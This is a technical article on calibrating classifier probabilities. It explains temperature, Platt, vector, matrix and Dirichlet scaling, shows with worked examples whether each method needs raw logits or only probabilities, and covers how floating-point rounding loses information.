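# Calibrating neural networks from their logits, and what this requires of the network

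## What calibration is and what a calibrator can see

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most classifiers also output a probability for each class, and calibration is the agreement between those probabilities and how often the classes occur. If a calibrated model gives each of a thousand patients a 40% chance of cancer, about 400 of them have cancer. Showing that the 40% is wrong takes many cases, because any one patient's outcome is consistent with it.

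Weather forecasters were concerned with calibration long before neural networks existed. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints a table from 1920 that groups 123 rain forecasts by the stated chance of rain. It rained on 8 of the 15 occasions (53%) when the forecast was between 40 and 49%, so those forecasts were somewhat too low. Modern neural networks more often give too high a probability to the class they pick. *Multiclass Calibration Assessment and Recalibration of Probability Predictions* (Vennos, Xing and Franck, 2026) includes a hard-to-recognise picture of an aeroplane for which an image network gave "plane" a probability of 0.94. Only about 80% of pictures with similar scores were planes.

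Many methods that correct such errors work on logits, the scores that a neural network converts into probabilities. Some classifiers have no logits, and the owners of others don't release them. So it matters in practice whether a method needs the logits or would do just as well with the probabilities.

### The top class and the whole vector

With more than two classes, "calibrated" can mean several things. Suppose a network outputs the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for cat, dog and fox on each of 100 photographs, and the photographs turn out to show 60 cats, 10 dogs and 30 foxes. The network picked "cat" with confidence 0.6 and was right 60% of the time, so its confidence in its top class is calibrated. Its full probability vector is not, because it gave dog a probability of 0.3 and fox 0.1, while 10% of the photographs showed dogs and 30% showed foxes.

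Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), whose *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* did much to make the subject popular in deep learning, defined calibration by the top class alone. Writing $\hat Y$ for the predicted class and $\hat P$ for its probability, they required

$$P(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

Full calibration applies the same condition to the whole vector. Among all inputs that receive the prediction $(p_1, \dots, p_K)$, class $k$ must occur with frequency $p_k$, for every $k$. Other definitions are weaker. Classwise calibration checks each class's probability separately, and does not guarantee that the top class is calibrated. Silva Filho and colleagues construct 40 predictions that pass the classwise test, although the top class is right only 35% of the time when its probability is 0.4. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*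 (2021) tightens the top-class definition by checking each predicted class separately. A classifier that is right 90% of the time when it outputs "cat" at 0.8, and 70% of the time when it outputs "dog" at 0.8, can pass the test of Guo and colleagues and fail this one.

How much calibration a user needs depends on the decision. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, the best rule is to raise the alarm only when the predicted probability of the event exceeds 4/(4+1) = 0.8. This rule works well only if the predictions are calibrated around 0.8. Someone who has to weigh several outcomes with different consequences needs the whole vector of class probabilities to be calibrated.

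### Post-hoc calibrators

One remedy is to train the network differently, but it takes less computation to keep the trained network fixed and correct its output with a post-hoc calibrator. This is a second, much smaller function that takes the classifier's output and returns corrected probabilities. The user fits it on a calibration set of labelled examples that played no part in training. A classifier performs better on its training data than on new data, so a calibrator fitted to the training data would push probabilities closer to 0 and 1 than it should, as *Probability calibration*, the guide to the calibration tools in the Python library scikit-learn, explains.

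Histogram binning, a simple calibrator and one of the oldest, sorts the predictions on the calibration set into bins, measures how often the event happened in each bin, and replaces every later prediction with the frequency for its bin. Applied to the 1920 forecasts, it would turn a 45% chance of rain into 53%. But that 53% comes from only 15 days and has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so the correction could easily be noise. Because calibration sets are often small, most calibrators have few parameters or some other strong constraint on their shape.

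### Measuring miscalibration

The most common measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It groups predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Silva Filho and colleagues give a toy example with 30 predictions and five equal bins. The lowest bin is empty, and the other four hold 7, 10, 11 and 2 predictions, with gaps of 0.05, 0.26, 0.30 and 0.05. The average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin, gives an ECE of 0.21. Real networks usually have a smaller ECE, though not always by much. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 16.5% for a 110-layer network and 4.9% for an old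 five-layer design, both before any correction.

ECE alone can mislead because its value depends on the number of bins, and because a classifier that ignores its input and always outputs the overall class frequencies has a perfect ECE of zero.

Log loss and the Brier score are computed without bins. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted vector and the outcome, written as 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. For the prediction (0.867, 0.117, 0.016), the log loss is 0.14 and the Brier score 0.03 if the first class is the true one, and 2.14 and 1.53 if the second is. The Brier score is at most 2, but log loss is unbounded, and a single example whose true class was given probability zero makes it infinite. Both are strictly proper scoring rules, which means that only the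 true probabilities get the best score on average.

Both scores, however, measure more than calibration. Each is the sum of a calibration loss and a refinement loss, which is the loss that remains when inputs from different classes receive the same prediction. Silva Filho and colleagues give an example with ten inputs. Four receive the prediction (0.9, 0.1, 0), of which three belong to class 1 and one to class 2. The other six receive (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), of which one belongs to class 1, three to class 2 and two to class 3. The average Brier score is 0.71, of which 0.19 is calibration loss. A perfect calibrator would remove the calibration loss by replacing the two predictions with (0.75, 0.25, 0) and (0.17, 0.5, 0.33). It could not reduce the remaining 0.52, because it receives the same vector for inputs from different classes.

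A lower Brier score does not by itself show that one model is better calibrated than another, because the model with the lower score may just be better at telling classes apart. Comparing one frozen model before and after correction avoids this problem. As Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) point out in *CalArena*, a benchmark of post-hoc calibrators, no function of a model's output can lower its refinement loss, so if the score improves after the correction, the calibration has improved.

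### Logits, softmax and the offset

A neural network that distinguishes $K$ classes ends by computing $K$ numbers of any size and either sign. These are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

With the logits (4, 2, 0), the exponentials are 54.6, 7.39 and 1, their sum is 62.99, and the probabilities are about (0.867, 0.117, 0.016). With the logits (14, 12, 10), the exponentials and their sum are all $e^{10}$ times larger, so the factor cancels and the probabilities are exactly the same.

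Taking logarithms of the softmax shows what has happened:

$$\log p_k = z_k - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The last term, the log-sum-exp, is the same for every class. It equals 4.14 for (4, 2, 0) and 14.14 for (14, 12, 10), and subtracting it gives (−0.14, −2.14, −4.14) in both cases. When one takes the difference between two classes, the term disappears altogether:

$$\log p_j - \log p_k = z_j - z_k$$

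The probabilities therefore determine every difference between logits. They omit only the offset, a single number per input that the log-sum-exp measures. This matches the number of free values, since the $K$ logits can vary independently but the $K$ probabilities must sum to one, which leaves $K - 1$.

The log-probabilities are themselves a valid set of logits, since the softmax maps them back to the same probabilities. A shift-invariant calibrator, whose result does not change when a constant is added to all the logits, therefore gives the same answer on log-probabilities as on the raw logits. A calibrator can gain from the raw logits only if it uses their offset from the log-probabilities and that offset carries information about whether the network is right. It is not obvious that the offset does, because the log loss, on which most classification networks train, depends only on the probabilities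 and does not favor any particular offset. Still, the offset varies from input to input as a by-product of the network's weights, and it might well vary with the difficulty of the input.

All this holds for exact numbers, but computers round. In single precision, the common 32-bit format, a probability becomes exactly zero once its logit trails the largest by a little over 100, and its logarithm is then unusable. If a program stores only the positive-class probability of a two-class problem, that probability rounds to exactly 1 much sooner, when the logit is about 17. Software has to work around such cases. For example, scikit-learn adds a tiny positive constant to each probability before taking the logarithm. So rounding can erase differences between logits that the algebra preserves, but only for very confident predictions.

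### Levels of access

What a calibrator can do depends on how much of the classifier its user can access. The table is ordered from least access to most.

| The calibrator receives | What this adds | Classifiers that can offer it |
|---|---|---|
| A label only | The chosen class or answer, with no stated confidence | Any classifier; many closed language models offer nothing more |
| Some probabilities | Logit differences among the listed classes, and the total left for the rest | Language-model services that list only the likeliest next words |
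| All probabilities | Every logit difference | Softmax networks, boosted trees, random forests |
| Raw logits | The offset | Softmax networks, boosted trees |
| Hidden layers | The numbers a network computes on the way to its logits | Networks whose weights the user holds |
| Gradients | How the output responds to small changes in the input or the weights | Networks whose weights the user holds |

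Boosted trees and random forests both combine many decision trees, but they compute probabilities differently. A boosted model adds its trees' numerical outputs and, for classification, usually passes the sums through a softmax or its two-class equivalent. For calibration, those sums are logits, although the model has no hidden layers. A random forest counts its trees' votes or, as in scikit-learn, averages their probabilities. It never computes a softmax, so it has no raw logits. One can still take the logarithm of its probabilities, except when every tree assigns a class zero probability.

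A network can in principle provide everything in the table, but its owner may not release it all. Companies that sell access to language models through a programming interface often withhold even the probabilities. Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) designed *Pinocchio* for that situation. It is a separate model that estimates whether an answer is correct without access to the logits, weights or internal states of the model that wrote it. The large public collections of predictions on tabular data that Berta and colleagues used also lack some of the information in the table. They cover boosted trees and neural networks but contain only their probabilities, so nobody can recover the offsets from those files.

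The literature has no settled vocabulary for these levels, and "black box" is especially confusing. Berta and colleagues use the term for any model that outputs probabilities. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), a survey of uncertainty in language models, reserves it for models that return only text, and classes methods that read token probabilities as white-box. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) puts probabilities and logits together in a middle "gray-box" category. A calibrator that Berta and colleagues call "black-box" may therefore be useless on a model that either survey calls a black box. The gray-box category also obscures the difference between probabilities and logits, which is the only distinction that matters in deciding whether a method needs raw logits.

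Researchers also disagree about whether the standard logit methods need the logits themselves or only the probabilities. Vennos and colleagues say that temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one fitted number, and the related vector scaling work only with access to the model's logits. Others routinely apply the same methods to probabilities. Silva Filho and colleagues treat methods for scores and methods for probabilities as interchangeable, because the softmax and its inverse convert one into the other. The temperature method in scikit-learn accepts either a classifier's raw scores or the logarithms of its probabilities, and Berta and colleagues fit every logit method in their benchmark on log-probabilities.

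Logits and probabilities are not quite interchangeable, because the softmax maps both (4, 2, 0) and (14, 12, 10) to the same probabilities and so has no true inverse. The lost information is a constant added to every logit. A shift-invariant method doesn't depend on that constant, so it can use probabilities instead of logits and lose nothing except to rounding. A method that is not shift-invariant can produce different corrections from raw logits than from log-probabilities, and which input works better has to be tested by experiment.

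## Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides all of a network's logits by one positive number, the temperature, before applying the softmax. The temperature is the only parameter and takes a fraction of a second to fit. The method is the usual baseline for new calibrators. Researchers usually describe it in terms of logits, but it works equally well from probabilities.

### Origins

The method descends from a correction for classifiers that gave no probabilities at all. A support vector machine, a popular classifier of the 1990s, outputs a score whose sign determines the class. Platt (1999) trained such a machine and then fitted a second function that turned its scores into probabilities. For a score $s$, Platt scaling computes

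$$P(Y=1 \mid s) = \sigma(as + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where the slope $a$ and the intercept $b$ minimise the log loss. Platt softened the labels slightly to avoid overfitting. With ten positive examples, the fit aimed at a probability of 11/12 for each of them instead of 1, as Lin, Lin and Weng (2007), in *A note on Platt’s probabilistic outputs for support vector machines*, explain.

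*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces the version without an intercept to the statistician David Cox, who used it in 1958 to test whether yes-or-no forecasts were calibrated. Cox multiplied the log-odds of each forecast, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, by a fitted slope. A slope of 1 meant the forecasts needed no correction, and a slope between 0 and 1 meant they were overconfident. Medical researchers still use variants of this test.

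Guo and colleagues applied the idea to networks with many classes in 2017 and knew of no earlier use of it for calibration. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it reduced the ECE of a 152-layer network from 5.5% to 1.9%. On a set of Reuters news articles, where the network was already well calibrated, the ECE rose slightly, from 0.85% to 0.91%. They tried six calibrators on 15 combinations of image network and dataset, and temperature scaling had the lowest ECE on ten of them. These results explain why the method became the default, but they come from networks of the mid-2010s and cover only the calibration of the top class.

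### Fitting the temperature

For logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ and a temperature $T$, the corrected probabilities are

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ the probabilities don't change. Higher temperatures move them all towards $1/K$, and lower ones move the top class's probability towards 1. The name comes from physics, where the same formula gives the probabilities of a system's states at a given temperature. Language models also use this formula to make text more or less random, but there the user usually picks $T$ by hand, whereas in calibration one fits it to labelled examples by minimising the log loss.

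Suppose a two-class network always gives its chosen class a logit 2 higher than the other class, so its confidence is always 0.88. If it is right on only 73 of 100 calibration examples, its log loss is 0.67. Dividing the logits by 2 lowers the confidence to 0.73, which matches the accuracy, and lowers the log loss to 0.58.

Any set of predicted probabilities implies an average log loss, the one that would result if the probabilities were correct. Mattei and Loureiro show in general that this implied log loss equals the observed one at the fitted temperature, which minimizes the observed loss. In the example, the original probabilities imply a log loss of 0.37, far below the observed 0.67, because the network is overconfident. At $T = 2$ both are 0.58.

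The log loss is a convex function of $1/T$, so a search for $T$ cannot get stuck in a local minimum. But Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) found in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* that the code Guo and colleagues had released did not converge properly. Over 1,365 experiments on tabular data with more than two classes, it raised the log loss by 0.028 on average, while another implementation of the same method lowered it by 0.015. Guo and colleagues have since fixed the fault, but it may explain some poor results for temperature scaling in older comparisons.

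The fit breaks down if the calibration set contains no errors. The log loss then keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, so the calibrator gives every top class a probability of 1. This can happen by chance when the network is accurate and the calibration set is small. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 or adding a little regularisation.

Dividing the logits by a positive temperature keeps them in the same order, so the predicted class and the accuracy don't change. For the same reason, temperature scaling can't correct a wrong order. The earlier network outputs (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for cat, dog and fox when the true frequencies are 60%, 10% and 30%, and no temperature can make fox more probable than dog. Minimising the log loss gives a temperature of about 2.3 and the probabilities (0.45, 0.34, 0.21). This lowers the log loss from 1.12 to 1.05 but makes the top class less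 calibrated, because the probability of cat was exactly right at 0.6 and is now much too low.

### Why calibrators use a logarithmic scale

Platt scaling and temperature scaling apply a linear correction to the logits rather than the probabilities. The softmax then always yields valid probabilities, whereas multiplying the probabilities themselves by 1.2 would turn 0.9 into 1.08. The logarithmic scale also separates confident predictions that look almost the same as probabilities. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9999 correspond to one error in 100 and one in 10,000, and their log-odds are 4.6 and 9.2.

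There is also a theoretical argument. Suppose that the scores of positive examples follow a normal distribution with mean $m_1$, that those of negative examples follow one with mean $m_0$, and that both have the same variance $v$. Let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ be the overall frequencies of the two classes. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of the positive class at score $s$ are

$$\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0} + \frac{(s-m_0)^2 - (s-m_1)^2}{2v} \;=\; \frac{m_1-m_0}{v}\,s \;+\; \frac{m_0^2-m_1^2}{2v} + \log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0}$$

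The $s^2$ terms cancel, leaving a slope times $s$ plus a constant, which is the form of Platt scaling. With means of 2 and −2, a variance of 8 and equally common classes, the slope is 1/2 and the constant is zero, so a temperature of 2 calibrates the scores exactly. If positive examples are a quarter as common as negative ones, the constant becomes −1.39, which Platt scaling can supply but temperature scaling can't.

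If the two variances differ, the $s^2$ terms do not cancel, and the exact correction is quadratic in the score. Extreme scores in either direction come mostly from the class with the wider spread, so the log-odds cannot be linear in the score.

Real scores are seldom exactly normal, but the logistic form doesn't require normality. Platt's chapter, *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*, starts from scores with roughly exponential distributions, and the log of the ratio of two exponentials is also linear. The assumption of equal spread matters more in practice, and according to scikit-learn's documentation, it often fails when one class is much rarer than the other.

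In 2,184 experiments on two-class tabular data, Berta and colleagues found that temperature scaling lowered the log loss by 0.0142 on average, Platt scaling on the log-odds by 0.0154, and a quadratic correction by 0.0181. Only the quadratic correction was significantly better than the others. The missing constant therefore harmed temperature scaling less than the theory would suggest, at least on these datasets.

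A more direct test of the logarithmic scale is to fit Platt scaling once to the log-odds and once to the raw probabilities, as scikit-learn does for classifiers that output only probabilities. *CalArena*, by Berta and colleagues, reports this comparison. On two collections of tabular experiments, the log-odds version lowered the Brier score by 0.0030 and 0.0025, while the raw-probability version lowered it by 0.0016 and 0.0005. On 13 image experiments, the reductions were 0.034 and 0.011 respectively. But the confidence intervals overlap in all three cases, and the raw-probability version did slightly better in log loss on the images, so the evidence favours the logarithmic scale but not overwhelmingly. Both versions started from predicted probabilities, whose logarithms can be taken without access to the network.

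### Why probabilities are enough

Temperature scaling gives the same result from probabilities as from logits. Let $L$ be the log-sum-exp of the logits, so that $z_k = \log p_k + L$. Then

$$e^{z_k/T} = e^{(\log p_k + L)/T} = p_k^{1/T}\, e^{L/T}$$

The factor $e^{L/T}$ is the same for every class, so it cancels when the softmax divides by the sum:

$$q_k = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

To apply a temperature without the logits, one raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one.

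Dividing the logits (4, 2, 0) by a temperature of 2 gives (2, 1, 0). The exponentials of these scaled logits are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the corrected probabilities are (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). Someone who has only the original probabilities, about (0.867, 0.117, 0.016), can get the same result by taking their square roots, which are 0.931, 0.343 and 0.126, and dividing each by the sum of the roots, 1.400.

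The two routes also give the same fitted temperature. Their probabilities are identical at every $T$, so the same $T$ minimises log loss on the calibration set for both.

Mattei and Loureiro worry that replacing missing logits with log-probabilities could lose information, but use this cancellation to show that it does not for temperature scaling. So Vennos and colleagues are too strict in saying that the method needs access to the logits. Temperature scaling works even on a random forest, as long as none of its probabilities is zero. Platt scaling on a two-class network also needs only the probabilities, because the log-odds equal the difference between the two logits. A support vector machine outputs only a score, so Platt scaling must use the score itself.

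### What sets temperature scaling apart

Many other functions would also make a network less confident. Mattei and Loureiro describe two properties that distinguish temperature scaling from them.

Of all the distributions with the same entropy as a temperature-scaled prediction, the scaled prediction is the closest to the original. The entropy of a distribution, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, measures how evenly it spreads its probability over the classes. Raising the temperature raises the entropy of every prediction, unless all its classes are tied. For example, a temperature of 2 turns (0.867, 0.117, 0.016) into (0.665, 0.245, 0.090), which raises the entropy from 0.44 to 0.83. No other distribution over three classes with an entropy of 0.83 is as close to the original, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_k q_k \log (q_k/p_k)$, where $p$ is the original distribution and $q$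 is the new one. The theorem dates from 1978 or earlier and requires a single top class and no zero probabilities.

Temperature scaling changes a prediction as little as possible for a given increase in uncertainty. That increase may be wrong for a particular input, because all inputs share one temperature. The change can also still leave dog more probable than fox.

Temperature scaling also keeps the predicted class. A more general calibrator multiplies the logits by a matrix $W$ and adds a vector $b$ before the softmax. Mattei and Loureiro prove that such a calibrator keeps the predicted class for all possible logits only if it is equivalent to temperature scaling. In the proof, when all logits are equal, all classes tie, and they must still tie after the correction, so every entry of $b$ must be the same. Ties among fewer classes then force $W$ to multiply every logit by the same positive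 number, apart from a term that it adds equally to all classes, which does not affect the softmax output.

They state the same result for linear functions of the log-probabilities, but their proof assumes inputs that can take any values, which log-probabilities cannot. The result is false for two classes. Consider a calibrator that replaces the odds $p/(1-p)$ with $p/\bigl(2(1-p)^2\bigr)$. The logarithm of the new odds is linear in $\log p$ and $\log(1-p)$. The new odds rise with $p$ and equal 1 at $p = 0.5$, so the predicted class never changes. The calibrator turns 0.8 into 0.91 and 0.2 into 0.14, whereas a temperature that turned 0.8 into 0.91 would turn 0.2 into 0.09. The result holds for three or more classes, because the two leading classes can then tie at many different probabilities, not only at 0.5.

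Except in the two-class case, a calibrator that is more flexible than temperature scaling but never changes the predicted class has to be nonlinear. Some of these calibrators compute a separate temperature for each input. But if a network regularly mistakes one class for another, a calibrator that can change the prediction may also make it more accurate.

### What rounding destroys

Rounding weakens the equivalence of logits and probabilities to a degree that depends on which probabilities a program stores. In the 32-bit format, a lone probability rounds to 1 at a logit gap of about 17, because the largest number the format can represent below 1 is about 0.99999994. The format is far more precise near zero because it stores a number's size separately from its digits, so it can represent 0.000000002 with about the same relative accuracy as 0.2.

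Suppose the logits are (20, 0). The second class has a probability of about $2.06 \times 10^{-9}$. A file with both probabilities contains 1 and $2.06 \times 10^{-9}$, and the difference between their logarithms is still 20. A file with only the first probability contains 1, whose log-odds are infinite. The software of Berta and colleagues replaces infinite log-odds with a limit of about 90. Dividing by a temperature of 2 then gives about 45 instead of 10. If the network was wrong about this input, the log loss is also about 45 instead of 10, and a few such errors can distort the fitted temperature.

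The table gives the approximate logit gap at which each kind of information disappears. Half precision and bfloat16 are 16-bit formats that save memory in large networks.

| Storage | A lone probability becomes 1 | A small entry in the full vector becomes 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 37 | 745 |
| 32-bit | 17 | 104 |
| Half precision | 8.3 | 17 |
| bfloat16 | 6.2 | 93 |
| Four decimals | 9.9 | 9.9 |

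The gap between the logits (20, 0) cannot be recovered from half-precision probabilities, because even when both are stored, they round to (1, 0). Small probabilities also become less accurate from a logit gap of about 10, well before they round to zero. In bfloat16, a probability stored alone rounds to 1 at an even smaller gap, but small probabilities stay above zero up to almost as large a gap as in 32 bits, with a relative error of up to about 0.4%.

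Rounding probabilities to four decimals, as someone might do to make a table readable, is worse for confident predictions. The logits (12, 2, 0) become (0.9999, 0.0000, 0.0000). Zero raised to any positive power is zero, so temperature scaling gives (1, 0, 0) at every temperature. Applied to the original logits, a temperature of 2 gives (0.991, 0.007, 0.002). If the second class is the true one, the rounded prediction has an infinite log loss that no temperature can reduce. Adding a tiny constant to each probability, as scikit-learn does, makes the loss finite, but the gap between the logits then depends on the constant rather than on the network. Small probabilities that don't round to zero are also unreliable. A stored 0.0001 can stand for anything between 0.00005 and 0.00015, a range of 1.1 on the logit scale. For less confident predictions, such as (0.867, 0.117, 0.016), four decimals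 are enough.

Careless arithmetic can cause similar losses before a result is stored. Platt's published pseudo-code computed the probability of the negative class by subtracting $p$ from 1. Lin and colleagues give an example where this subtraction returns zero even in 64-bit arithmetic, although an equivalent formula gives the correct value of about $1.6 \times 10^{-28}$. On one of their two datasets, the original code averaged 589 overflow errors per fit and ended with a slightly worse fit, while their rearranged version produced no overflow errors.

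Rounding seems to matter little in practice when full probability vectors are stored in 32 bits. On image networks, Berta and colleagues found that temperature scaling gave the same Brier scores from raw logits as from stored probabilities, up to the fifth decimal. People who publish predictions in a smaller format can avoid most of the loss of precision by storing log-probabilities. In half precision, a log-probability of about −20 has an error of less than 0.01, while the probability itself would round to zero.

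## Vector and matrix scaling, tested on image segmentation

Temperature scaling treats all classes alike, so it can't correct a network that gives dog a higher probability than fox when foxes are more common. Guo and colleagues also proposed vector scaling and matrix scaling, which fit separate parameters for each class and can correct this error. Unlike temperature scaling, however, these methods can give different results for raw logits and log-probabilities.

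### Formulas and parameter counts

Vector scaling multiplies each logit by its own weight $w_k$ and adds a bias $b_k$ before the softmax:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{w_k z_k + b_k}}{\sum_j e^{w_j z_j + b_j}}$$

For the cat, dog and fox network, weights of 1 and biases of (0, −1.10, 1.10) are enough. The biases divide the probability of dog by three and triple that of fox, which turns (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) into the true frequencies, (0.6, 0.1, 0.3).

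Matrix scaling lets the corrected score of each class depend on the logits of all classes. It replaces the weights with a $K \times K$ matrix $W$:

$$q = \text{softmax}(Wz + b)$$

A positive entry in the row for fox and the column for dog raises the probability of fox whenever the logit for dog is high. This helps if the network often mistakes foxes for dogs.

For $K$ classes, vector scaling has $2K$ parameters and matrix scaling has $K(K+1)$. That is 20 and 110 parameters for 10 classes, 200 and 10,100 for 100 classes, and 2,000 and about a million for 1,000 classes. Adding the same row of numbers to every row of $W$, or the same number to every bias, changes all the scores by the same amount and leaves the softmax output unchanged. Matrix scaling therefore has $K^2 - 1$ effective parameters.

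Checking only the top class can hide the need for separate corrections, as Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues showed in *Beyond temperature scaling* (2019). They tested a 32-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Temperature scaling lowered its ECE from 4.5% to 0.8%, and a statistical test at the 1% level no longer rejected the hypothesis that its confidence in the top class was calibrated. But the same kind of test firmly rejected classwise calibration. For one class, the predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies in the same direction in every bin, and for another class they erred in the opposite direction.

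Matrix scaling also has a theoretical justification. For two classes, Platt scaling can be justified by assuming normally distributed scores, and Berta and colleagues extend this argument to $K$ classes. If the logits of each class follow a multivariate normal distribution, and all classes have the same covariances, matrix scaling is the exact correction. If the covariances differ, the exact correction is quadratic and has $K^3 + K^2 + K$ parameters. They considered that too many to fit, so they did not go beyond matrix scaling.

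### How unequal weights bring in the offset

Suppose vector scaling has the weights (1, 0.5, 0.5) and no biases. The logits (4, 2, 0), (14, 12, 10) and (−6, −8, −10) differ only in their offset, so they all encode the prediction (0.867, 0.117, 0.016). After vector scaling, they give very different predictions.

| Input | Scores after weighting | Corrected probability of class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Logits (4, 2, 0) | (4, 1, 0) | 0.94 |
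| Logits (14, 12, 10) | (14, 6, 5) | 0.9995 |
| Logits (−6, −8, −10) | (−6, −4, −5) | 0.09 |
| Log-probabilities of any of the three | (−0.14, −1.07, −2.07) | 0.65 |

Adding a constant $c$ to every logit adds $c\,w_k$ to the score of class $k$. With $c = 10$, the score of class 1 rises by 10 and the other two scores rise by 5, which multiplies the odds of class 1 by $e^5$, or about 148. With $c = -10$, the odds fall by the same factor, and class 1 is no longer the predicted class.

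In matrix scaling, adding a constant $c$ to every logit adds $c$ times the sum of row $k$ of $W$ to the score of class $k$. This leaves the softmax output unchanged only if the added amount is the same for every class, so matrix scaling is shift-invariant exactly when all rows of $W$ have the same sum. Vector scaling is the special case in which $W$ is diagonal. Its row sums are its weights, so it is shift-invariant exactly when all the weights are equal. The biases do not affect either condition.

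An offset that is the same for every input does no harm, because the fitted biases can cancel it. But if the offset varies between inputs, a calibrator with unequal row sums gives different corrections to identical predictions. These differences add noise unless the offset indicates which predictions are wrong, in which case they could be useful. A later section discusses this possibility.

Software and papers still commonly define these methods on the raw logits. For instance, the documentation of the uncertainty toolkit *probly* (2026) describes vector scaling as an affine transformation of the logits with one scale and one bias per class.

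### Two repairs

One way to remove the dependence is to force all rows of the matrix to have the same sum. A program can fit the off-diagonal entries freely and then set each diagonal entry to whatever brings its row to the common total. Take this matrix:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.5 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.25 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix has the weights from the table on its diagonal, but each of its rows sums to 1. It turns the three sets of logits into (4, 2, 1.5), (14, 12, 11.5) and (−6, −8, −8.5), and class 1 gets a probability of 0.82 each time.

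The constraint restricts matrix scaling only slightly, leaving $K(K-1)$ of its $K^2 - 1$ effective parameters. It restricts vector scaling much more, because it forces the weights to be equal and leaves only one shared temperature and a bias for each class.

The other repair is to keep the calibrator as it is and give it log-probabilities instead of logits. For matrix scaling, this produces

$$q = \text{softmax}(W \log p + b),$$

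which is the method that Kull and colleagues call Dirichlet calibration. They arrived at it from a different direction. Suppose that the probability vectors a classifier outputs for inputs of class $k$ follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over vectors of positive numbers that sum to one. Its density is proportional to $\prod_j p_j^{\alpha_{kj}-1}$, where the $\alpha_{kj}$ are positive parameters. If $\pi_k$ is the overall frequency of class $k$ and $B_k$ the constant that normalises its density, Bayes' rule gives

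$$\log P(Y = k \mid p) = \sum_j (\alpha_{kj} - 1)\log p_j + \log \pi_k - \log B_k + \text{a term common to all classes}.$$

This is linear in the log-probabilities, with $\alpha_{kj} - 1$ as the matrix entries and $\log \pi_k - \log B_k$ as the biases. The method doesn't require the predictions to follow Dirichlet distributions, just as Platt scaling doesn't require normally distributed scores.

Unlike the constrained matrix, Dirichlet calibration can keep unequal row sums, because its input no longer contains the offset. Each log-probability equals its logit minus the largest logit, plus the logarithm of the top probability, $\log p_{\text{top}}$. The score of class $k$ therefore includes $\log p_{\text{top}}$ times the sum of row $k$, so unequal sums let the balance between classes shift with the network's confidence. A matrix with equal sums can do this only through the differences between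 logits. For 20 classes, Dirichlet calibration has 399 effective parameters and the constrained matrix has 380.

In their theoretical argument, Berta and colleagues remove the offset by subtracting the average logit from each logit, instead of using log-probabilities. This turns (4, 2, 0), (14, 12, 10) and (−6, −8, −10) all into (2, 0, −2). With the weights (1, 0.5, 0.5), class 1 then gets a probability of 0.84, rather than the 0.65 it gets with log-probabilities. Weights fitted on one kind of input therefore can't be reused on the other, even though both inputs contain the same information.

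Dirichlet calibration needs only probabilities, so it works on classifiers that have no logits. Kull and colleagues tested it on 21 tabular datasets with 11 types of classifier, including decision trees, naive Bayes and nearest neighbours. They replaced zero probabilities with the smallest positive number that 64-bit floating point represents at full precision. They then ranked eight calibrators and the uncorrected classifier by log loss. A regularised version of Dirichlet calibration had the best average rank, 2.7 out of 9, against 5.7 for temperature scaling.

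### Fitting a large matrix

Matrix scaling did badly in the original experiments of Guo and colleagues. They concluded that any calibrator with tens of thousands of parameters would overfit a small calibration set, even with regularisation, which adds a penalty for large parameters to the loss. Later work has shown that regularisation can prevent this overfitting, but only if the penalty is well chosen.

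Kull and colleagues penalised the off-diagonal entries and the biases separately and left the diagonal free, so a strong penalty on the off-diagonal entries gives something close to vector scaling. They chose both penalty strengths by cross-validation on the calibration set. They tested the method on 14 image networks, each with 5,000 or 6,000 calibration images and up to 100 classes.

On six of the networks, fitting pushed the off-diagonal entries nearly to zero, and deleting them changed the log loss by less than 0.0001. On the other eight, deleting them made the log loss significantly worse, and the full matrix also beat vector scaling. On a network that reads house numbers, one fitted entry raised the probability of the digit 2 whenever the network had given a high probability to 8. After this correction, the network misread 26 fewer 2s as 8s. So mistakes between particular pairs of classes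 are common enough to matter in some networks but not in others.

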